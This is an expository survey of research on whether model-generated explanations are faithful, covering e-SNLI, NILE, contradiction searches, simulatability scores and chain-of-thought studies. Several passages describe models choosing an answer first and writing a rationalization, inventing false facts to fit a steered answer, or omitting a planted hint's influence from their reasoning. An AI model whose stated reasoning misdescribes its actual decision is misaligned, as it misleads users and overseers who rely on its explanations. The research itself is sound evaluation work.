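In the label-first version, the label loss has a weight of 0.6 and the explanation loss 0.4, but the explanation still accounts for most of the total. After training, the generator's perplexity was 10.58, which is an average loss of ln 10.58, or about 2.36, per word. A twelve-word explanation therefore adds about 0.4 × 12 × 2.36 = 11.3 to the total, while a classifier that guessed among the three labels would add only 0.6 × ln 3 = 0.66. This imbalance did not noticeably reduce the classifier's accuracy, which was 83.96%, compared with 84.01% for the same classifier trained without explanations. That gap is smaller than the usual variation between training runs.

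Camburu and colleagues also trained two versions that generate the explanation first. One of them uses attention, which lets the generator draw on particular words of the two sentences as it writes. The researchers graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand.

| Version | Correct labels | Correct explanations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label first | 83.96% | 34.68% | 22.40 |
| Explanation first | 81.59% | 49.8% | 24.14 |
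| Explanation first, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% | 27.58 |

(The 34.68% counts only the 80 pairs that the system had labelled correctly.)

Writing the explanation first lowered accuracy by about two points, but the best explanation-first version produced nearly twice the share of correct explanations as the label-first model. The order can't explain all of that improvement, because about half of it came with attention, and Camburu and colleagues report no label-first version with attention. They also tuned the label-first model for label accuracy and the other models for predicting the human explanations.

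The version with attention has a higher BLEU score than people's explanations get when scored against each other (22.51), although more than a third of its explanations are wrong. Because overlap scores are unreliable on this dataset, researchers usually check 50 to 100 explanations by hand. Abzianidze (2023) complains in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* that this is slow, unrepresentative and hard to replicate. *e-SNLI* is still used, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

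Explanations also deteriorated much more than labels on unfamiliar text. Camburu and colleagues tested the label-first system on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from many genres, and it labeled 57.16% of the pairs correctly. They then read the explanations for 100 pairs. Only 1.92% of the explanations given with a correct label were correct, and most of the explanations were nonsense or off topic. The generator could fail even when the classifier, which works from the same features, chose the right label.

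### Does the text decide the label?

Camburu and colleagues argue that when the explanation-first system gets a label right, one can be more confident that it did so for the right reasons. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*, separate two properties that this argument runs together. An explanation is causally faithful if the prediction depends on it, and explanatorily faithful if it reflects how the model made the decision. Explanation-first systems have the causal kind by design, since the second network has nothing but the text to go on. (Siegel and colleagues note that researchers later called this order chain-of-thought, the now common practice of having a language model write out its reasoning before it answers.)

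This meets part of the objection to a second black box. But Kumar and Talukdar (2020) argue in *NILE* that a network trained to explain the correct label must work out that label before writing the explanation. It could then write a sentence in the form people use for that label, and the second network would only have to recognise the form.

In the data, people tend to explain contradictions with "cannot X and Y at the same time" and neutral pairs with "just because X doesn't mean Y", so the form alone often reveals the label. In one published example, the premise describes a doctor and an assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis is that a man is eating a sandwich. One explanation-first model wrote that a person cannot be looking at "a medical and a book" at the same time. This is nonsense, but it has the form of a contradiction, and the second network output the correct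 label. The label did depend on the text, but the single word "contradiction" would have worked just as well.

Removing the leakage wouldn't fix the design. Camburu and colleagues point out that "A woman is a person" can explain both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why the same sentence contradicts "There is no person in the park". A network given only this explanation would have no basis for choosing between the two labels. The system therefore needs explanations that reveal their labels, and a generator can use such explanations to pass on a label it has already selected.

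Testing whether the generator decides first would mean examining its activations, as researchers have done with newer language models that write their reasoning before answering. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They averaged each model's activations just before it began to reason, separately for questions it later answered "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the averages to predict its answers to new questions. The predictions' AUC, a standard score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was above 0.9 on most tasks but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped the models most.

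They then added this difference to the activations while the models generated text, which often reversed the answer. Some of the models' reasoning then included false facts that fit the new answer. In one case, the reasoning began with the statement that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they were still changing the activations when the model generated its final answer, so they may have altered the answer directly as well as through an earlier decision.

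Activations can also give a false impression that a model has decided. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied puzzles in which a model mentions several candidates before settling on one. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, they could read that candidate from its activations 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. So the activations may show which word is coming next rather than what the model will conclude. With another model and task, though, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. This problem is less of a threat to the predictions of Cox and colleagues, who read the activations before the reasoning started, when the model was usually still some way from stating its answer.

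Neither study tested the *e-SNLI* generators. But models seem to decide early most often when they can answer without writing anything first, and an ordinary classifier labels 84% of these sentence pairs correctly with no explanation. A generator trained on the same pairs could easily choose a label before writing its first word.

### An explanation for every label

*NILE* tries to prevent the generator from deciding the label and passing that decision on through its explanation. It uses three generators, one each for entailment, contradiction and neutral, and trains each only on human explanations for that label. For every sentence pair, each generator produces an explanation supporting its label. Another network scores the three explanations, and the model predicts the label whose explanation scores highest. Because each generator always supports the same label, the form of its explanation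 can't reveal which label is correct.

In the main version, the scoring network receives both the sentence pair and the explanations, and the system labels 90.73% of the test pairs correctly. A similar classifier that doesn't use explanations labels 91.49% correctly. When the scoring network receives only the explanations, accuracy is between 84.13% and 88.11%, depending on how it combines them.

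Form can still cause trouble when the scoring network sees the sentences. It may recognise from the wording that an explanation argues for entailment, disregard what it says and simply check whether the first sentence entails the second. To discourage this, Kumar and Talukdar trained the network to score a pair's own explanation above explanations of the same form from other pairs. They then compared versions with and without this extra training on three tests:

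| Input to the scoring network | Without extra training | With extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences and their explanations | 91.6% | 91.3% |
| Sentences only | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| Explanations only | 69.4% | 46.1% |
| Sentences with explanations from other pairs | 88.1% | 35.3% |

Without explanations, both versions fall to 33.8% because the design gives all three labels the same score, so the fall is not evidence that they rely on the explanations. When given explanations written for entirely different sentences, the version without extra training still got 88.1% of the labels right (last row), so it had mostly ignored their content. That version also does better with explanations alone (third row), but this doesn't show that it is the more faithful one.

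After the extra training, mismatched explanations reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. The label now depends on more than the form of the explanation, though not necessarily on its reasoning. An explanation from another pair will usually mention the wrong things, such as dogs when the sentences are about firefighters. The network learned to reject such explanations, which it could do by checking the topic. A harder test would use explanations that mention the right people and objects but draw a false connection between them. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that the network may have learned other shortcuts, and think the design's main advantage is that these are easy to test for.

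Their comparison system shows why tests like these are necessary. It chooses a label without using any explanation, then prints the text that the generator for that label wrote. *NILE* uses the same generators, so whenever the two systems agree on a label, they print the same sentence. A reader therefore can't tell from the sentence whether it helped to determine the label, as in *NILE*, or had no influence on it, as in the comparison system.

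### Searching for contradictions

Shuffling explanations requires a system that takes them as input, but another kind of test requires only querying the system and reading its answers. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, looked for contradictions in the explanations of the best explanation-first model. They kept the premise and searched for a new hypothesis that would make the model generate an explanation that contradicted its earlier one.

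To find contradictory explanations, the researchers trained a second network to infer a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation. For each explanation the model had given, a program listed statements that contradicted it, either by deleting "not" or by putting the content into a template for another label. For instance, "A dog is a type of animal" becomes "dog is not animal". The second network then proposed a hypothesis that might lead the model to make one of these statements. The researchers gave the model this hypothesis with the original premise and counted a success only if its new explanation exactly matched a statement on the list.

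In one premise, a man in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted "entailment" and generated the explanation that snowboarding is done outside. For "The guy is outside", it predicted "contradiction" and generated the explanation that snowboarding is not done outside.

Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 1,044 contradictions. Only 540 were distinct, because different hypotheses often produced the same contradiction. The researchers read 100 of the distinct contradictions and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. One unrealistic hypothesis described a child "riding a helmet with a helmet on". The 82% rate suggests about 443 realistic contradictions, or 4.51% of the number of test pairs.

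The researchers found no contradictions by hand. They read the explanations for the first 50 test pairs, along with 20 that mentioned women and all 16 that mentioned snowboarding. They also tried some pairs known to confuse similar models. The model correctly explained that a swan is a bird and that not all birds are swans. So someone using the model might go a long time without noticing a contradiction, even though a simple search could produce hundreds.

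A contradiction shows that at least one explanation misdescribes the model's decision or that at least one decision was faulty, but it doesn't show which. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model shown a photograph of a dog. Asked whether there is an animal in the picture, the model says yes, because there is a dog. Asked whether there is a husky, it says no, because there is no dog. If the model detected the dog the first time but missed it the second, both explanations are faithful and the second decision is faulty. If it detected the dog both times and correctly decided that it was not a husky, the second explanation is unfaithful.

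The snowboarding example is just as ambiguous, although the model took its labels from the text. The generator may have been inconsistent about where people snowboard and written a false sentence, which caused the wrong label. Or some feature of the shorter hypothesis may have led it to select "contradiction" first and then fit snowboarding into the usual formula. Kumar and Talukdar cite the contradictory explanations as support for their claim that the generator selects the label first, but these explanations are equally consistent with both accounts.

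The test also misses explainers that are consistently wrong. An explainer that attributed every pneumonia label to haze in the lung would never contradict itself, even if the classifier had relied only on the tag in the corner of the X-ray.

### Making explanations agree

A better search finds more contradictions. In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) generated the contradictory statements using ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts and word relations. Besides adding and removing "not", their program could replace a word with its opposite. On WT5-base, a newer explanation model, the old search took ten days and found contradictions for 2.19% of the *e-SNLI* test pairs, while the new one took 40 minutes and found them for 12.88%. The 4.51% from 2019 therefore probably reflects the search method as much as the model.

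More convincing explanations were not always more consistent. On a set of commonsense questions, people rated WT5-base's explanations at 0.55 out of 1 and those of an older model, CAGE, at 0.43. But the search found contradictory explanations for 0.95% of the questions with WT5-base and 0.42% with CAGE.

Jang and colleagues then tried to reduce contradictions by adding relevant facts from ConceptNet to each input. WT5-base had explained one label with the claim that a dirt bike is a motorbike, and another with the claim that it is not. When the input included the fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, the model gave the first explanation both times. Across the test set, the search's success rate fell from 3.13% to 2.42% for NILE and from 12.88% to 11.45% for WT5-base, though the second fall was not statistically significant.

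The researchers also report that, with the extra facts, the search no longer found a contradiction in 58% of the cases where it had previously succeeded, and that about 20% of the contradictions it still found were new. Together these figures would imply that contradictions fell by nearly half, much more than they did for either model on *e-SNLI*. Both figures are averages that include the commonsense questions, where CAGE's contradiction rate fell by about three quarters.

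Other researchers train models directly for consistency. In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) give the example of a language model that says sparrows can fly because all birds can, then says penguins cannot. They had other language models write follow-up questions to an explanation, along with answers that agreed with it, and trained the model on these questions and answers. They then measured how often the model's answers to follow-up questions matched what a reader would expect from its explanation, using a language model as the reader. The score rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the datasets used for training and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others.

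Chen and colleagues give "all birds can fly so penguins can fly" as an example of a consistent training answer. It removes the contradiction by making the second answer false. This can't have been the usual effect, because the trained model's answers became slightly more accurate on average. Chen and colleagues found that the model sometimes improved by giving a more precise explanation, and sometimes by keeping the explanation and changing its answers to the related questions.

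For someone who wants to understand an existing model, only a change to the explanation will do, because new answers mean a different model to explain. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, let developers choose. They ask a language model for a general account of its behaviour and, separately, for its response to a particular request. Another program or model gives the two a score *φ* for how well the account predicts the response. The training uses the same technique as the reward for bird descriptions, and the gradient of its loss is

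$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\nabla\log p(\text{response})+\nabla\log p(\text{account})\big)\,\varphi\Big].$$

Keeping only the first term trains the model to respond in the way its explanations describe, while keeping only the second trains it to give explanations that fit its responses.

Training the explanations raised another model's score from 36% to 92% at predicting refusals of new requests. Training the responses instead reduced failures on a test of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%. The second result is useful for safety, but it came from changing the model's behavior to match its explanation rather than making the explanation more accurate.

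Language models judged whether accounts and responses agreed in these experiments, but Pres and colleagues also ran one that needed no such judge. They trained a model to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own bias, then trained it to state biases that fitted its own sequences. For ten coins left out of the second stage, the *R*² between the stated biases and the model's actual flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match.

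An accurate description of a bias predicts the flips but doesn't explain how the network produces them, and a rule that predicts refusals has the same limit. *Cross-Examiner* (2025), which uses one model to question another about its explanations, similarly concedes that although detecting contradictions is worthwhile, consistency is "not a substitute for faithfulness".

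## Testing whether generated reasons track the model's answers

An explainer that never contradicts itself may still write reasons that are unrelated to the model's answers. To test for a connection directly, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, damaged the model's input and checked whether the answer and the reason got worse together.

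Both groups used T5, a language model that takes in text and produces text. It needs no separate classifier because it can write a label as a word and then continue with a reason. They trained it on the sentence pairs of *e-SNLI* and on CoS-E, a much smaller set of multiple-choice commonsense questions with human-written reasons. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human-written reason is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

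### What an observer gains from a reason

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. A good explanation should make the observer's predictions more accurate, but high accuracy doesn't prove that the explanation was good. The observer may guess the output from the input alone, or the explanation may give the output away, which is called label leakage. Park and colleagues' participants guessed whether a hidden answer was right, and label leakage could account for the whole improvement in their guesses.

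Hase and colleagues don't treat leakage as a fault in itself. They estimate that people's own explanations leak the label for about 97% of the sentence pairs and 85% of the commonsense questions.To adjust for both problems, the observer predicts the model's output on each example three times: from the input *x*, from the explanation *e*, and from both. Write *c<sub>i</sub>* for the result on example *i*, with 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The benefit of the explanation is

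$$d_i=c_i(x,e)-c_i(x),$$

which is 1 if the explanation corrects a wrong prediction and −1 if it spoils a right one. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) splits the examples by whether the explanation alone reveals the output, averages the benefit in each group, and then averages the two results:

$$\text{LAS}=\frac12\left(\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,c_i(e)=1}d_i+\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,c_i(e)=0}d_i\right),$$

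where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>0</sub> are the sizes of the groups. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 explanations leak, and the observer does as follows:

| Observer's correct predictions | 900 leaking | 100 not leaking | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the input alone | 720 (80%) | 70 (70%) | 790 (79.0%) |
| From input and explanation | 891 (99%) | 52 (52%) | 943 (94.3%) |
| Change in points | +19 | −18 | +15.3 |

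The explanations raise the observer's accuracy by 15.3 points to 94.3%. Those that give the answer away raise it by 19 points, but the rest mislead the observer and lower it by 18. The adjusted score averages these two effects, giving (19 − 18) / 2, or 0.5. The misleading explanations have little effect on the raw figures because there are so few of them.

However, the adjustment only partly corrects for leakage. Suppose the 900 leaking explanations merely state the answer and the other 100 are blank. The observer's accuracy rises from 80% to 100% in the first group and stays at 70% in the second. The adjusted score is then 10, although the observer could not have learned anything about the decisions from these explanations. Splitting the examples keeps the larger leaking group from dominating the score, but within that group the score still compares an explanation that gives away the answer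 with no explanation.

### Four designs and one attempt at training

Hase and colleagues compared four designs that combine two choices. The explainer either receives a label to justify or works from the input alone. Its explanation is either a side output of the T5 that answers the question or an extra input to a second T5 that chooses the answer. When the explainer receives labels and a second T5 chooses the answer, the explainer writes one explanation for each possible answer, much as in *NILE*.

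| Source of explanations | Sentence pairs: observer correct | Sentence pairs: adjusted score | Questions: observer correct | Questions: adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.36% | 4.31 | 90.11% | 14.73 |
| Side output, no label | 93.72% | −15.83 | 81.05% | −7.07 |
| Side output, label given | 99.97% | 4.34 | 92.31% | −1.31 |
| Extra input, no label | 93.87% | 0.55 | 82.21% | 3.76 |
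| Extra input, one per label | 99.84% | 6.74 | 88.53% | 10.32 |

(In the first row, the observer predicts the label that people chose.)

Explainers that received a label beat their counterparts that did not on both datasets, and the last design did about as well as people. BLEU scores would not have shown the difference, because all four designs scored between 19.41 and 20.94 on the sentence pairs. But an explainer given a label is also the most likely to rationalize. It probably does well here because its text fits the output that the observer has to predict.

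The scores also vary considerably. When the researchers retrained everything from two other random starting points, the score of −15.83 became −5.55 and −4.66, although the ranking of the designs mostly held. Replacing the observer with another network, RoBERTa-Large, lowered the score for people's explanations of the sentence pairs from 4.31 to −1.09.

They then tried to train explainers for the score. The explainer and the observer learned together, and the explainer's reward was

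$$r=\alpha\,p(\hat y\mid x,e)-(1-\alpha)\,p(\hat y\mid e).$$

The first term is the probability that the observer assigns to the model's output *ŷ* given both the input and the explanation. The second term penalises explanations that reveal the output by themselves. With *α* at 0.8 or 0.9, the penalty was fairly mild.

One training method was REINFORCE, which was also used for the bird explainer. Training was unstable, and two of the four scores fell. The other method treated the choice of words as continuous so that ordinary training could adjust it. This reduced leakage from 85.58% to 75.21% in one case, but only one of the four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant, a rise from −15.83 to −10.08. A new random start had changed the same score by more than that, so the attempt can't count as much of a success.

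### An observer that is also a neural network

The observer in these experiments was a T5 model trained on the outputs and explanations of the model it had to predict, so testing the second black box required a third. The researchers could check the observer's predictions against the model's actual outputs, so they didn't need another black box to test the observer.

It remains uncertain whether a person would gain what the observer gained. Three of the researchers took the observer's role for 600 examples. They agreed with the trained observer about leakage in 78% of cases. But of the 159 explanations that had corrected one of the trained observer's predictions, only 50 also corrected the researchers' predictions. People were also better at predicting people, and networks at predicting networks, by about 13 points on average.

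One likely reason is that the trained observer had learned from many explanations by the same explainer, while the researchers had no practice. A network can learn that a certain phrase usually goes with "neutral", even if the phrase means nothing to a reader. Online workers' ratings of the explanations didn't follow the adjusted score either, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

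A trained observer can show that a text contains information about the model's output. This doesn't establish that people can use the information or that the text describes how the model reached the output.

### Why pipelines did worse

Wiegreffe and colleagues first compared two ways of using T5. In a pipeline, one T5 writes a reason and a second chooses the label from the reason alone, as in the explanation-first version of *e-SNLI*. In a joint model, a single T5 writes the label and then the reason. The joint model labelled 90.81% of the sentence pairs correctly and the pipeline 89.11%. The gap was much larger on the commonsense questions, where the joint model scored 64.84% and the pipeline 53.47% on the first release of CoS-E, and 55.61% and 45.45% on a later release with more answer choices.

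One problem is that a reason for a commonsense answer often doesn't contain enough information to identify the answer. For example, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is meant to be read with the question, which the second T5 never receives. Even with reasons written by people, adding the question raised accuracy from 84.84% to 90.42% on the first release and from 68.63% to 80.84% on the later one. For the sentence pairs, whose reasons were meant to stand alone, adding the pair itself raised accuracy by only about one point.

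As Kumar and Talukdar argued, the first network in a pipeline also has to work out the answer, although this one was never trained on answers. When the second T5 received the joint model's reasons instead, it answered 62.00% of the questions in the first release correctly, up from 53.47%. Wiegreffe and colleagues take this as a sign of better reasons, but the gain could equally come from leakage, since the joint model writes its reason after choosing a label.

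But a joint model could learn to answer and to imitate human reasons as two separate skills. The next two tests check for signs of this.

### Adding noise and hiding words

T5 represents each word of its input as a list of numbers. In the first test, the researchers added random noise to those numbers, gradually increasing its variance. At each noise level, they counted how many labels had changed and measured how much the reasons still helped another T5 find the correct label. If the noise had changed many labels but left the reasons sensible, or the reverse, it would have been very unlikely that the same process produced both.

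On the first release of CoS-E, labels and reasons were both fairly stable up to a variance of 15, and both broke down between 15 and 20. At 15, the model still chose "have fun" for the hamburger question and gave a usable reason. At 20, its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". The other datasets showed the same pattern.

This is weak evidence of a connection because the model can barely write at that level of noise. Some answers counted as wrong only because the model left out the word that separates the label from the reason. Even two unrelated skills in one network would both fail once the network could no longer read its input.

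The second test asks whether the label and the reason depend on the same input words. For an input word with the numbers *x<sub>i</sub>*, its importance to the label is

$$a_i=\sum_{k\in\text{label}}\big\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\,\ell_k\big\rVert_1 ,$$

where *ℓ<sub>k</sub>* is the score that the model gave to the *k*-th word it wrote. The gradient measures how much that score would change if *x<sub>i</sub>* changed slightly, and the bars add up the sizes of its entries. Summing over the words of the reason instead gives the importance to the reason.

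The researchers then hid the most important 10%, 20% or 30% of the words in every example, retrained the model on what was left and compared it with a model trained with the same number of random words hidden. On all the datasets, hiding the words that mattered to the label damaged the reasons more than random hiding did, and hiding the words that mattered to the reasons damaged the labels more.

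A faithful explainer needs to pass tests like these. If a change to the input alters the label but not the reason, the reason can't be a description of what produced the label. But an unfaithful explainer can also pass. The imagined classifier outputs "contradiction" whenever the input contains "sleeping". Hiding that word would damage both the label and the reason about sleeping and playing football, even though the label never depended on the football. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore describe their tests as a sanity check, necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

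### Predicting the answer to a different question

An explanation can give away the answer it was written for without giving away the answer to another question, so one way to deal with leakage is to have the observer predict the model's answer to a different question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. In their example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly is not hard to find.

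For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten related questions. People judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and the researchers discarded those without one. An explanation's precision is the share of the remaining questions to which the model gave the implied answer. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, GPT-4's precision was 83.9% when it explained its answer afterwards and 81.1% when it reasoned before answering. GPT-3.5 scored about 77% either way.

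Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when Chen and colleagues made the models justify answers the models had rejected, so the measure does detect bad explanations. People's ratings of how convincing the explanations were had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.01), so they didn't help identify the imprecise ones. The researchers didn't have anyone predict the answers without an explanation, so the explanations' own contribution is unknown.

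Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made that comparison using questions from the same collection. With GPT-4's explanations, the accuracy of 28 participants rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Language models in the same role gained far more, about 15 points for a strong one and 30 for a weak one. Some of that may reflect a greater willingness to guess, because without an explanation the weak one was right only 40.5% of the time on one set of yes-or-no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing. On the items that people also judged, a language model's prediction matched the person's about 60% of the time. A gain measured with a trained observer may therefore be a poor guide to how much explanations help human readers.

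The choice of new questions matters as well. A question invented by a language model may test whether the observer shares the model's general knowledge, not whether the explanation was accurate. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used records from real datasets instead, such as descriptions of patients who might have heart disease. After a model had diagnosed one patient and explained why, five other models predicted its diagnosis of a second patient who differed in at most two features. The result is a share of the possible improvement:

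$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error and scores 0.30. On cases that were not designed to trick the models, explanations removed between 11.0% and 36.5% of the errors for the 18 models tested, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points.

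However, 5–15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. When GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women, it chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

### Training for prediction, again

Six years after the first attempt to train explanations for an observer, Hase tried again with larger models. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model's written reasoning when it helped another model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In one setting, they planted a hint in the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion. After training, the reasoning was much more likely to mention that the hint had changed the answer, and a monitor's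 score for detecting the hint's influence rose by about 35 points. In a second setting, with more varied questions, prediction of the model's answers improved by about 2 points. The improvement in mentioning hints didn't carry over to this second setting.

Planted hints are convenient because the researcher already knows the cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for causes that nobody had planted in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). They had an AI agent search real conversations for odd behaviour and run experiments on each case. In one case, Google's Gemma misdescribed the output of a short computer program in 26 of 30 attempts when the program's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b". The agent's explanation was that the original names had misled the model.

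These experiments can test any explainer by measuring whether its text helps an observer predict which edits will change the behaviour. Three tools that read a model's activations, including natural language autoencoders, did not help the observer. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's outputs stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

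Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the agent's explanations. The trained models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with specific, confident predictions that were often wrong. Training models to answer yes or no to "would this edit change your answer?" worked better. These models improved on new conversations and on planted hints, and did about as well as a stronger outside model that had only the transcript.

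### Does the explanation have to come from the same model?

If an explanation draws on a model's internal state, it should predict that model better than an explanation from elsewhere. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. These are the shares of errors that each kind of explanation removed:

| Explained models | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
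|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The researchers read the consistent advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The right-hand column seems at least as informative, because it shows that another model with no access to the explained one provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, presumably because capable models have learned similar things about what causes heart disease. The remaining advantage need not come from introspection. A model that gives age a lot of weight will cite age in its explanation and rely on it for the next patient, even if it wrote the explanation without using its earlier computation.

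Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar in questions about short passages. Step-by-step reasoning from one Llama model improved predictions of its own answers to other questions by 24.0 points, and predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 on average. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the new question was when that office was founded. Any model that read the passage carefully would decline to answer. Reasons that models wrote after answering added only 2.8 to 4.5 points.

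Karvonen and colleagues ran a stricter comparison. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. When trained on the same data, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. A separate explainer therefore had no disadvantage on this task, but neither model showed any sign of using its own internal state to predict itself.

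## MaNtLE: a general explainer trained on synthetic classifiers

If one model can learn to predict another from examples of its behaviour, an explainer may need neither human reasons nor access to activations. Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023) built *MaNtLE*, an explainer based on this idea. It takes about ten inputs, with the label a classifier gave each one, and writes a sentence stating the rule the labels seem to follow. The sentence covers a group of decisions rather than a single one, and the explainer can describe classifiers that weren't used in its training.

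The inputs are rows of a table, with values such as a person's education and working hours. This allows training without human explanations, because a program can generate a rule, fill a table with random values and label each row by the rule. The rule is then the correct explanation of the labels.

### Inventing the training tasks

Menon and colleagues generated about 200,000 of these tasks, each with five columns. In one, the rule is "If hwyw greater than 1528, then 5". Rows with 7826 and 6668 in the column "hwyw" have the label 5, while a row with 1201 has the label "Not 5". The column names are random letters because the explainer learned less well when the same name appeared in tasks with different rules. Nonsense names also keep the explainer from guessing. A text generator can guess that a western grebe has a red eye, but it can only get information about "hwyw" from the rows.

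Some rules join conditions with AND or OR, some contain "not", and some include a word such as "seldom" or "certainly" that indicates how often the rule holds.

Menon and colleagues turned each table into text and trained T5-Large, a version of the T5 language model, to write the rule that produced the labels. The loss is the usual word-by-word penalty for departing from a reference sentence, but here the reference is that rule. Naming the wrong column therefore raises the loss, whereas in the X-ray example the loss rose when the explainer mentioned the tag that the classifier had actually used.

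### From six rows to a sentence

Suppose a classifier predicts a high income for married people who work more than 40 hours a week. The explainer doesn't know this and receives only these rows:

| Row | Education | Married | Hours | Predicted income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | school | no | 38 | not high |
| 2 | degree | no | 48 | not high |
| 3 | degree | yes | 50 | high |
| 4 | school | yes | 45 | high |
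| 5 | degree | no | 55 | not high |
| 6 | school | yes | 30 | not high |

A program writes the first row as "example 1: education equal to school. married equal to no. hours equal to 38. income equal to not high." It does the same for the other rows and ends the text with "explanation:". The explainer then continues the text.

Menon and colleagues tried three ways of getting a sentence. The simplest takes the most likely one. Another generates 20 candidates and keeps the one that matches the most predictions. The last makes the explainer start a sentence with each column name in turn, and again keeps the best match. For the six rows, it might produce these candidates:

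| Candidate | Rows matched |
|---|---|
| If education equal to degree, then income is high | 3 of 6 |
| If married equal to yes, then income is high | 5 of 6 |
| If hours greater than 42, then income is high | 4 of 6 |

The system would print the rule about marriage, which is wrong only on row 6. Adding "AND hours greater than 40" would make the rule match all six rows, but MaNtLE seldom produces rules that join conditions with "AND". In one test task, the true rule was "If aehw equal to no AND hxva equal to africas, then tupa", and MaNtLE gave only the condition on "hxva".

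### Comparing the rule with the classifier

A program can read the sentence, apply it to any row and compare the result with the classifier's label. If *f* is the classifier and *r* the stated rule, their agreement on *N* inputs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i)=f(x_i)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Menon and colleagues call this "faithfulness" when they compute it on the inputs that the explainer received, and simulatability when they compute it on new ones. Neither measures faithfulness in the usual sense, because both look only at the classifier's outputs.

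This lets people check the explanation even though nobody can interpret T5-Large. For example, the marriage rule predicts a high income for a married person who works 20 hours a week, but the classifier does not, so this one case shows that the rule is flawed. "Because it has a red eye" can't be tested this way because it makes no definite prediction about the next bird.

Menon and colleagues compared MaNtLE with two established methods. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of one input, collects the classifier's outputs for them and fits a simple weighted sum of the features to those outputs, giving the closest copies the most weight. It exposed the classifier that told Christian documents from atheist ones by words such as "Posting". (That word appeared in 22% of the training documents, and 99% of those were about atheism.)

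The same researchers later developed *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which searches for an if-then rule such that at least 95% of altered copies that meet its conditions keep the original label. For one income model, it found that living in the US, being married and working more than 45 hours a week were together enough for a prediction of over $50,000.

The comparison covered three tasks: predicting income, reoffending and the purchase of travel insurance. For each task there were four types of classifier. These are the averages over all twelve combinations:

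| Method | Agreement on the ten inputs explained | Agreement on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| Anchors | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| MaNtLE, most likely sentence | 55.6% | 53.3% |
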